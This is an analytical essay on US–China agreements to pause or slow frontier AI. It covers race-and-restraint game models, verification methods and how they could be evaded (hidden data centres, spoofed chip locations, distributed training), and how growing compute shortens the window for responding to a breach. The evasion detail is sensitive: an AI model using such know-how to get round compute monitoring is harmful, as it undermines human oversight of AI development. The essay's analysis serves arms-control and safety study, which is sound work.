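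Restraint becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their results and those of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments should do more than publish who is ahead. Openness is most useful when each side has agreed limits to enforce and enough time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also favours restraint but does not rule out a race.

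### Leaders who doubt the danger

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. assume that both governments see the same risk, which they list as a limitation. Suppose instead that in the worked example one leader puts the risk of racing at 70% and the other at 10%. The first would hold back if the second did. But the second expects more from racing whatever the first does. If the first holds back, the second expects 90 from racing and 47.5 from restraint, and if the first races, it expects 45 and 0. Knowing this, the first leader races too. One leader's scepticism is therefore enough to cause a race that both consider worse than mutual restraint.

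The sceptic still has a weak reason to sign an agreement, since mutual restraint is worth 47.5 and a mutual race 45. Stopping the sceptic from cheating is harder. Suppose a country that notices cheating in time immediately joins the race, so the cheater gets the value of a mutual race instead of the value of racing alone. Deterring a leader who fears racing less then requires a higher chance of timely detection.

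| Risk the leader expects from racing | Chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 10% |
| Above 52.5% | None |

Better evidence of danger and better inspection can therefore partly substitute for each other. Punishing a cheater with economic sanctions or the loss of data centres would also reduce the detection needed, because the cheater would lose more than its head start. A leader who put the risk below 5% would still see no benefit in the agreement.

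Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This could make them underestimate the danger of losing control, but it could also make them less likely to start a preventive war, since they would see little to gain or fear from superintelligence. The leaders most likely to race are those who believe superintelligence would bring dominance and are confident that it would stay under their control.

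Some of the people building AI do not have that confidence. The LessWrong post says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Whether that makes the race an assurance game depends on how much worse than losing they think catastrophe would be, and neither man decides for governments. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits as signs that governments, too, see the potential harm as growing. These show growing concern, but not how a president would weigh a 10% chance of catastrophe against the prospect of beating a rival.

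## Can each side check that the other is complying?

In the earlier worked example, a leader who saw only a 10% risk in racing would keep an agreement only if cheating had about a 94% chance of being caught in time. To come close to that, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and whether anyone has hidden some.

Most proposals focus on chips because people can copy everything else in AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, says that large clusters are visible, that engineers can measure computing power, and that governments can withhold hardware in a way they cannot withhold data or algorithms. Checking a ban on large training runs would then mostly mean accounting for machines.

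*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared work. Inspectors must confirm that a data centre did the work its operator reported, and that the resulting models have the properties the operator promised, such as passing a safety test. They must also confirm that the data centre did nothing else and that nobody has a secret data centre. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's proposed treaty, which would make anyone with more than 16 H100s register, would require inspectors to do much more.

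### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count where companies make them. The industry depends on ASML, on TSMC, which also does most of the packaging that joins chips to memory, and on only three makers of fast memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that inspectors follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until a registered data centre installs it. If a chip left the factory but never arrived, the count would not add up, and governments could halt production. China's own factories would have to admit auditors too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

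The chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million chips unexplained, about 5% of the total. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A puts the traceable share at 98.5%, which would leave less than a third as many unexplained. Plan A assumes that inspectors can use chip companies' sales records, which researchers working from public sources don't have, so the two estimates are compatible. But nobody has yet shown that the records are good enough to trace 98.5% of the chips. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

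Inspectors could visit declared sites almost immediately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates such inspections as deployable now, but adds that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A cheaper version is a video tour in which a remote auditor directs the person holding the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes such tours for enforcing American export controls, which would let governments test the methods before a treaty depended on them.

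Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's signal came from at most 150 kilometres away. The inspector would learn only the chip's rough position and would not need to enter the building. But anyone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this.

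### Looking for hidden sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or other chips with the same computing power, uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment usually used for much larger buildings, so the site looks odd from above. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier using satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

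Smaller data centres look ordinary. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with standard air conditioning. Electricity records are of limited help, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. Inspectors would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

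Those figures apply when nobody is trying to hide sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. Their 10 MW threshold comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's compute limit. A hidden container of 100 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Reaching the 10^27 FLOP limit in MacAskill's joint project would take 100,000 H100s about as long, and 10,000 H100s more than three years. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce MacAskill's limit, but they could not enforce MIRI's, which depends on inspectors having tracked the chips before they disappeared.

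Another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips is that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Outside researchers are still getting better at finding the large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a public database, built from satellite images, permits and other open sources, which then covered 13 large American data centres with about 15% of the computing power chip companies had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 99 sites, whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total.

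### Telling training from ordinary use

Under a halt or a slowdown, data centres could keep running approved models for customers. The same chips can train new models, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

One approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares every job, inspectors confirm a sample, and the operator then shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. The margin for error can be very small. If the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s could not account for 5% of its chip time in one month, the missing time would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's limit but only about a thousandth of MacAskill's.

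A cruder approach is to restrict what a group of chips can send to the outside. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips running a trained model for users mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a group could easily send text, but it would need more than a day to send an update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and engineers could build most of the restriction with slightly modified equipment. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning, a newer training method, needs much less communication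 than older ones.

The most thorough approach is to record what goes in and out of the chips and repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, sets out how American inspectors might do this in a Chinese data centre without reading customers' conversations:

1. A device on the network cable, known as a tap, turns all passing data into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. Only the hashes go to the Americans.
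2. The Chinese operator sees the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. It also keeps the original data.
3. Later, the Americans pick some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. Computers that China, the United States and a third party each trust repeat the calculation separately. If the approved model really produced the recorded answer, they should all get it too.
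5. The computers release a result only if they agree, and by default it says no more than whether the sample passed.

Random checks can be rare and still be effective, because a training run involves many operations. If inspectors repeat one operation in 100,000 and a secret run needs a million, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 22,000. This assumes that the tap captures everything and that repeating a calculation would expose the cheating. Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they handle at once. Cankaya proposes that the operator record these details as it goes.

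An inspector can't learn from any of this what people are using an approved model for. If a treaty banned some AI research, as MIRI's would, software would have to scan the requests and answers and flag forbidden work. Scher points out that AI companies already screen the use of their own models this way and could easily add banned research to what they screen for. It would be harder to prove to other countries that the screening covered every copy of a model, since a few unmonitored chips are enough to run one.

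### Chips that report on themselves

Better chips could make much of this equipment unnecessary. Many chips already have security features that check which software is running or keep data encrypted during processing. Baker and colleagues think stronger versions of these features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's activity, with the smallest margin of error.

But China would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, or the reverse. Cankaya mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the layout intact and was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for 30 years to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore recommends that each side bring its own computer and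 that they share only simple optical parts, such as glass fibres that split a signal in two, which either side could examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway for network traffic based on the same principle.

Another option is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

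### People who might talk

Whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need no new technology, and they can reveal any kind of violation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends heavily on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

As a rough calculation, if 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so that year. If the government chooses its staff carefully and frightens them enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Automation would make secrets even easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know and the AI systems doing the research could not be interviewed or recruited in the usual way.

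Governments can use their intelligence agencies without a treaty, and the think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign computing power. However, a country may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing its sources. That matters if it wants to persuade allies to support sanctions or convince a sceptical public that the other side cheated.

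### Six layers, three of them available

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent and think a full version of any one could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Drawing on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They also say a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

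If the layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, six layers would catch it 98% of the time, which is enough even for the sceptical leader who needs 94%. Three layers would catch it 87.5% of the time, which is not enough. The three layers available today are also the ones that depend on people, so they tend to fail together. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower schemes and interviews, and would be harder for foreign spies to penetrate.

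The estimates in the table come from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, Koopmanschap and Barten, Cankaya and the other works above. Some of the costs and times are targets, because nobody has installed the equipment on a large scale.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Time, cost or main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of chip production | Feasible now | Needs access to a few companies' factories |
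| Visits to data centres | Ready now | A lot of labour, and foreigners on site |
| Remote video tours | Mostly established | Intrusive |
| Satellite images | Ready for sites above about 10 MW | Needs no permission |
| Chips that report their location | Needs better protection against tampering | New chips, or an extra processor |
| Strong security features in chips | Unsolved technical problems | May mean replacing existing chips |
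| Secure processor beside each chip | Design stage | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Limits on outside connections | Possible with slightly modified equipment | Effectiveness in dispute |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Prototypes | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready now | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | In use | Hard for others to confirm |

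Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would need monitoring equipment in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse each other's records confidentially. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because governments could make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more. But they expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research.

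Plan A is more optimistic about time and much more specific about cost. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising their interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, followed by perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, or $30 million to $300 million for a $30 billion data centre. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, cost would be a poor reason to reject an agreement. The year or two that Plan A allows for developing the equipment is a bigger worry, since takeoff could begin in 2027.

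Engineers have started building some of the tools for checking compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so its work is more informative than a company's own demonstration. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. However, the trials are still tiny and take place in friendly laboratories, which is much easier than monitoring a gigawatt site owned by a hostile government.

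### What hidden chips could do

If Plan A's inspectors found 98.5% of today's chips, about 300,000 would still be missing. In one place, those chips would use roughly 300 MW and be easy to see, so a cheater would have to spread them out. That would slow the work and mean more people knew about it.

There would be many more chips by the time of a deal in 2029. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, as quoted in a comment on the plan, forecasts that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100s' worth, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover it later. That much compute could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about eight days. A secret project of this size could break any of the proposed training limits, so Plan A's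 safety depends on the project being too slow to overtake everyone else.

The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion runs about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for smaller shares, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would be about 26 times slower than one with all of it. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about 26 years, with a range of 10 to 44, which fits Plan A's forecast of more than a decade. But no single company has all the world's compute, and the secret project would be only four or five times slower than a company with a tenth of it. The project could also use research that others had published, and if AI already did most AI research when the deal began, it could run capable AI researchers from the first day.

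The plan reports substantial uncertainty here, and members of the team had different intuitions, so a treaty should not rest on the longer figure alone.

### Inspection that exposes secrets

The methods that governments could use now mostly require them to let foreign inspectors into their facilities, while less intrusive methods are still in development. This is a severe form of an old problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not enough to threaten either side's security. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions. They find this trade-off in the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, the Cold War, and the attempts to disarm Iraq after 1991.

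AI makes the trade-off worse in some ways. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, and even a short description of a new training method could save a rival months of work. A full register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, which matters more if governments adopt threats of sabotage as a deterrent.

The main remedy is to let inspectors learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. The precedent in nuclear inspection is a device that measures a warhead's radiation, compares it with the expected reading, and shows only whether the warhead passed. Cankaya's sealed computers would do the same for AI. Sensitive data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form, and the owner could monitor every signal that left. A dishonest inspector could still learn one bit of information by deliberately making the equipment fail, so the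 two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need for the sealed computers. This mathematical technique lets an operator prove that an approved model produced a given answer without revealing the model. Cankaya treats it as a fallback because it is not yet mature enough. Under Plan A, research would be published, so either method would have fewer secrets to protect.

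Even with better equipment, the two governments would have to decide how to respond to a failed check, which could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If they screened five million and the system wrongly flagged one in a million, they would have five false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give a cheater an excuse. The governments would need to agree beforehand on how an investigation proceeds and how much more each must reveal at every stage. Cankaya leaves much of that procedure open.

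Verification can also do harm domestically. Baker and colleagues warn that it could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They propose limiting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of equipment that can switch chips off. The AI Futures Project wants lie detectors developed. These would make interviews far more useful, but they would also be very attractive to dictators.

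### Weapons and military data centres

Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. Data centres are easier to monitor because they stay in place, use a lot of power and depend on a supply of specialised chips. A drone is small, one of thousands, and may carry only a modest processor, and its owner could load different software after the inspector had left. Few armed forces would allow a proper check of the software, because the inspector would have to see how the weapon finds its targets, and so also how to fool it.

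An agreement to prevent superintelligence could leave out most of these devices, because a drone does not have the compute to train a frontier model. But it would have to cover military data centres, which can hold the same chips as civilian ones. If a government could keep inspectors away by declaring a site secret, it could easily cheat there. Armed forces would therefore have to accept monitoring at some of their most sensitive sites, or shut down the large clusters there and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

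## How long can an agreement last while AI keeps improving?

Catching a cheater is useful only if there is still time to respond. If inspectors discover that China has secretly resumed frontier development, the United States can restart its own, but it must do so before China's lead becomes decisive. The response window is the time between China resuming development and its lead becoming decisive. Inspectors who need ten months to find a covert project are fast enough if the window is a year, but not if it is six months.

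The time a country would need to overtake its rival after breaking the agreement can shrink even while both countries comply. Suppose they stop improving their AI but go on building data centres, as they would under Plan A. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a government that breaks the agreement in the third year has many more chips than in the first, so it can overtake its rival's frozen models sooner.

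### A model of the shrinking window

The economist Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Compute, K, grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ · e^(gt)

Time t is in months, and Gan chooses g so that compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the rate

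dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where x is the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable, and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F. Research is ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The exponent ε is 1/2, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and covers the second half of the distance in the last three.

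The follower, whose capability is F_B, advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and accelerates at the rate γ as compute grows. The second term is copying, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and stops when the follower catches up. Copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

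A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why this time falls. If the gap is G, catching up takes

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. For a follower six months behind to need 12 months, copying must contribute about 3.9 times as much as its own research at the start. After two years of pause, compute is 16 times as large and the follower's own research is four times as fast. Copying is no faster than before. The formula then gives a catch-up time of about 5.1 months, and Gan's full model gives 5.74.

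### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. In the model, each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

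If monitoring would find a cheater m times a month on average, the chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, and the cheater gets the value of a race instead of a breakout. Writing C for the value of cooperation, B for a breakout and R for a race, cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

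A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country pays η for every unit of m, and will not pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. An agreement can last only while

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The shortest window that this rate of monitoring can protect is 6.89 months.

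| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each government. Cooperation is worth slightly more than that at month 18, but less by month 24. It stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race than accept the cost of inspections.

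Surprisingly little monitoring is needed, because a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating. The sceptical leader in the earlier example needed 94%. Gan's countries have much more to lose from getting caught than that leader, who thought a race was almost as good as mutual restraint. However, if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. A cautious government might not accept an agreement that depended so heavily on its rival correctly calculating that cheating isn't worth the risk.

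### How much the date depends on the inputs

The numbers are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and takes several of the technical inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Of the inputs Gan varies one at a time, compute growth and monitoring cost change the date most. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months would move the date only to month 19.1.

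More equal rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in a race after a breakdown, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the date would move to month 10.8.

The assumed danger of racing has an even larger effect. In Gan's takeoff model, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, twice the risk the governments assume in the example. If they assumed the higher figure, the leader would at first rather let a cheater advance than restart the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less deadly, until cooperation became possible at month 6.1. It would then last until month 10.4.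 In a milder version, with a 28% risk of catastrophe from a race, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only about three days.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen models would give the follower a strategic advantage. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader noticed nothing for 36 months, the follower would overtake those models. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to surpass human scientists, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower would therefore gain a decisive advantage only if it could exploit its temporary lead, perhaps by attacking the leader's data centres. Month 18.9 is not a forecast, but growing compute gives governments less time to respond under all these inputs.

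### How long a pause would need to last

In Gan's model, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts this to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. The leader could cut the risk to 29% by pausing alone, almost matching a 12-month agreement, but it could not pause alone for longer without falling behind. An agreement therefore helps mainly by extending the pause beyond the first year.

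On these figures, an agreement that lasted only 18.9 months would still be very valuable. But they rest on the assumption that once one country has AI that surpasses human scientists, the other country's AI is no longer dangerous. If the other country also has to go through its full takeoff, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk. The figures also depend on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades, in which case a pause of two or three years would not be enough.

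### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040, and an agreement that ended at month 18.9 would cover less than a third of it. But compute would grow more slowly during the pause than in Gan's example. Forethought quotes figures from the plan in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040.

Gan assumes fourfold growth, which matches the rate Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gave for training compute. The total stock of compute may grow more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, while Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* describes OpenAI's capacity as roughly tripling each year.

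Plan A also makes the two countries much more alike, because they share a capability ceiling and publish their research. Between equals, a cheater is ahead immediately, so the question is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Gan calculates this time as

w(d) = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γD) − 1) · e^(−γd)]

where D is the number of months needed at the start of the pause and d is the number of months since then. The table sets D to 12 and applies the formula to different growth rates, keeping Gan's values and monitoring cost. It shows when the window falls below 6.89 months.

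| Growth of compute per year | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan's assumption) | 12 |
| 3 times (OpenAI's capacity) | 15 |
| 2.25 times (2025 forecast for the world) | 19 |
| 2 times (Plan A's pause, fastest) | 22 |
| 1.6 times (Plan A's pause, middle) | 32 |
| 1.3 times (Plan A's pause, slowest) | 60 |
| No growth | No limit |

Plan A's pause would last its full five years only at the slowest growth rate in its own forecast. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the 12-month starting window comes from an example in which AI can automate engineering but is still well below the best scientists. Plan A would pause AI at the other end of Gan's scale, where the same compute makes research ten times as fast and a cheater might need only weeks to gain a decisive lead.

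With a one-week window, deterrence would need 52 times as much monitoring as with a 12-month window. Gan's two countries would pay for it only if monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as in the example. Automatic equipment in every data centre might be that cheap, but Gan's costs are not in dollars, so they cannot be compared with Plan A's estimates. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres would reduce the monitoring needed, if the threat were believable.

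If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause would continue. The two governments would then have less time to respond to a breakout than at any earlier point, and would depend more on the agreement.

### Better algorithms and spreading chips

In Gan's model, inspectors can always find more violations if governments spend more. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, describes 15 developments that would make restraining AI much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

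| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Chips that nobody can trace; new chip makers that nobody tracks; training spread over many small sites; failed bans on research; society's dependence on AI; war or a wider spread of AI powers |
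| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible punishments |

Better algorithms are especially hard to deal with because people cannot unlearn them. MIRI's treaty would let anyone own 16 H100s without registering them. In a year, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP needs 2,000 times as much. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, then after about seven years the same chips could train an equally capable model in a year. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 a year, they could do so after less than two years. Inspectors would then have to find every small cluster in the world.

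Restricting research could make a large difference while people still do most of it. If a ban slowed this progress to a tenth of its present speed, the largest slowdown consistent with Scher's rough guess about research effort, the seven years would become about 70 and the two years about 19.

Inspectors may also have to watch how people use AI. Some models become more capable when they spend longer on a problem, so a model trained within the legal limit could still become dangerous with enough computing time. Barnett thinks this risk might be manageable if reaching dangerous capability took a lot of compute, because the model would have to run in large data centres that inspectors already monitored.

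The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly, and smuggled chips leave few records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips.

Ordinary phones and computers are a more distant problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. No government could secretly use that many. But if an economic boom multiplied the number of devices by ten, the share would fall to 0.5–1%, and better algorithms would reduce it further.

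A dangerous model would be hardest to control once it existed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The largest models with public weights take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive.

By this definition, Plan A involves deliberately creating catastrophically dangerous models, since its expert-level AIs could do AI research. Barnett would rather stop before anyone trains such models, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest there may be little time left to do so.

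Barnett does not estimate when restraint will become impossible, and argues that nobody would recognise the moment in advance. Governments do not know how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. This uncertainty is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions now, such as tracking chips and steering small buyers towards renting computing power. It is a weaker reason for an immediate halt, because it does not show how soon restraint will become impossible.

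### Ways to make an agreement last longer

Limiting the growth of compute addresses the problem in Gan's model most directly. If the number and quality of chips stayed constant, the response window would too. Plan A already has a mechanism that could help. Rodriguez and Cox describe tradable compute limits, which the plan would use to control economic growth. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, concedes that a version that mainly limited compute, with looser limits on algorithms, would be "more enforceable". But if algorithms kept improving, a fixed number of chips could still train increasingly dangerous models. A long pause would therefore need limits on both compute and algorithms, which makes it much closer to MIRI's halt.

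*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, rejects an argument some people once made that growing compute was a reason to advance AI quickly. They thought that if AI always needed most of the world's computing power, there would be no huge stock of spare chips for a sudden breakthrough to use. The page calls this plan "suicidal" because alignment research is so far behind. Limiting the supply of chips would prevent the same sudden jump in AI capabilities without a race.

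A pause stays worthwhile for longer if development can restart quickly after a cheater is found. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting moves the last worthwhile date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify restarting. They should also require faster detection as the pause goes on. A rule that inspectors must find any breakout within a year is barely adequate on the first day. After 12 months of pause, a cheater needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who took ten months would meet the rule but still be too late.

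Halving the resources needed for monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8 of Gan's planned 36-month pause. Anyone who started cheating after that could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Better verification equipment could therefore help sustain a pause of that length almost as much as a cap on compute. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the military and commercial secrets it might expose.

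The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's example, the follower is normally half as productive as the leader at safety research. If it matched the leader, the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. If the same reduction applies to the governments' assumed 10% risk, that risk falls to 6.8% and the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less attractive, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the shortest window they can protect falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. Cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. This holds as long as checking the safety work does not raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

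Protecting research from theft would also give the leader more time. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time at the start, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. This counts against Plan A's policy of publishing almost everything, although publication has other benefits.

Governments could also make a long pause out of shorter terms that they renew. A fixed end date discourages cheating late in a term, because the other country will soon restart anyway. Finke warns that the date also gives lobbyists an obvious moment to press for an end to the limits. Renewal would work better if governments limited chips throughout the term and used each review to tighten the deadlines for detection.

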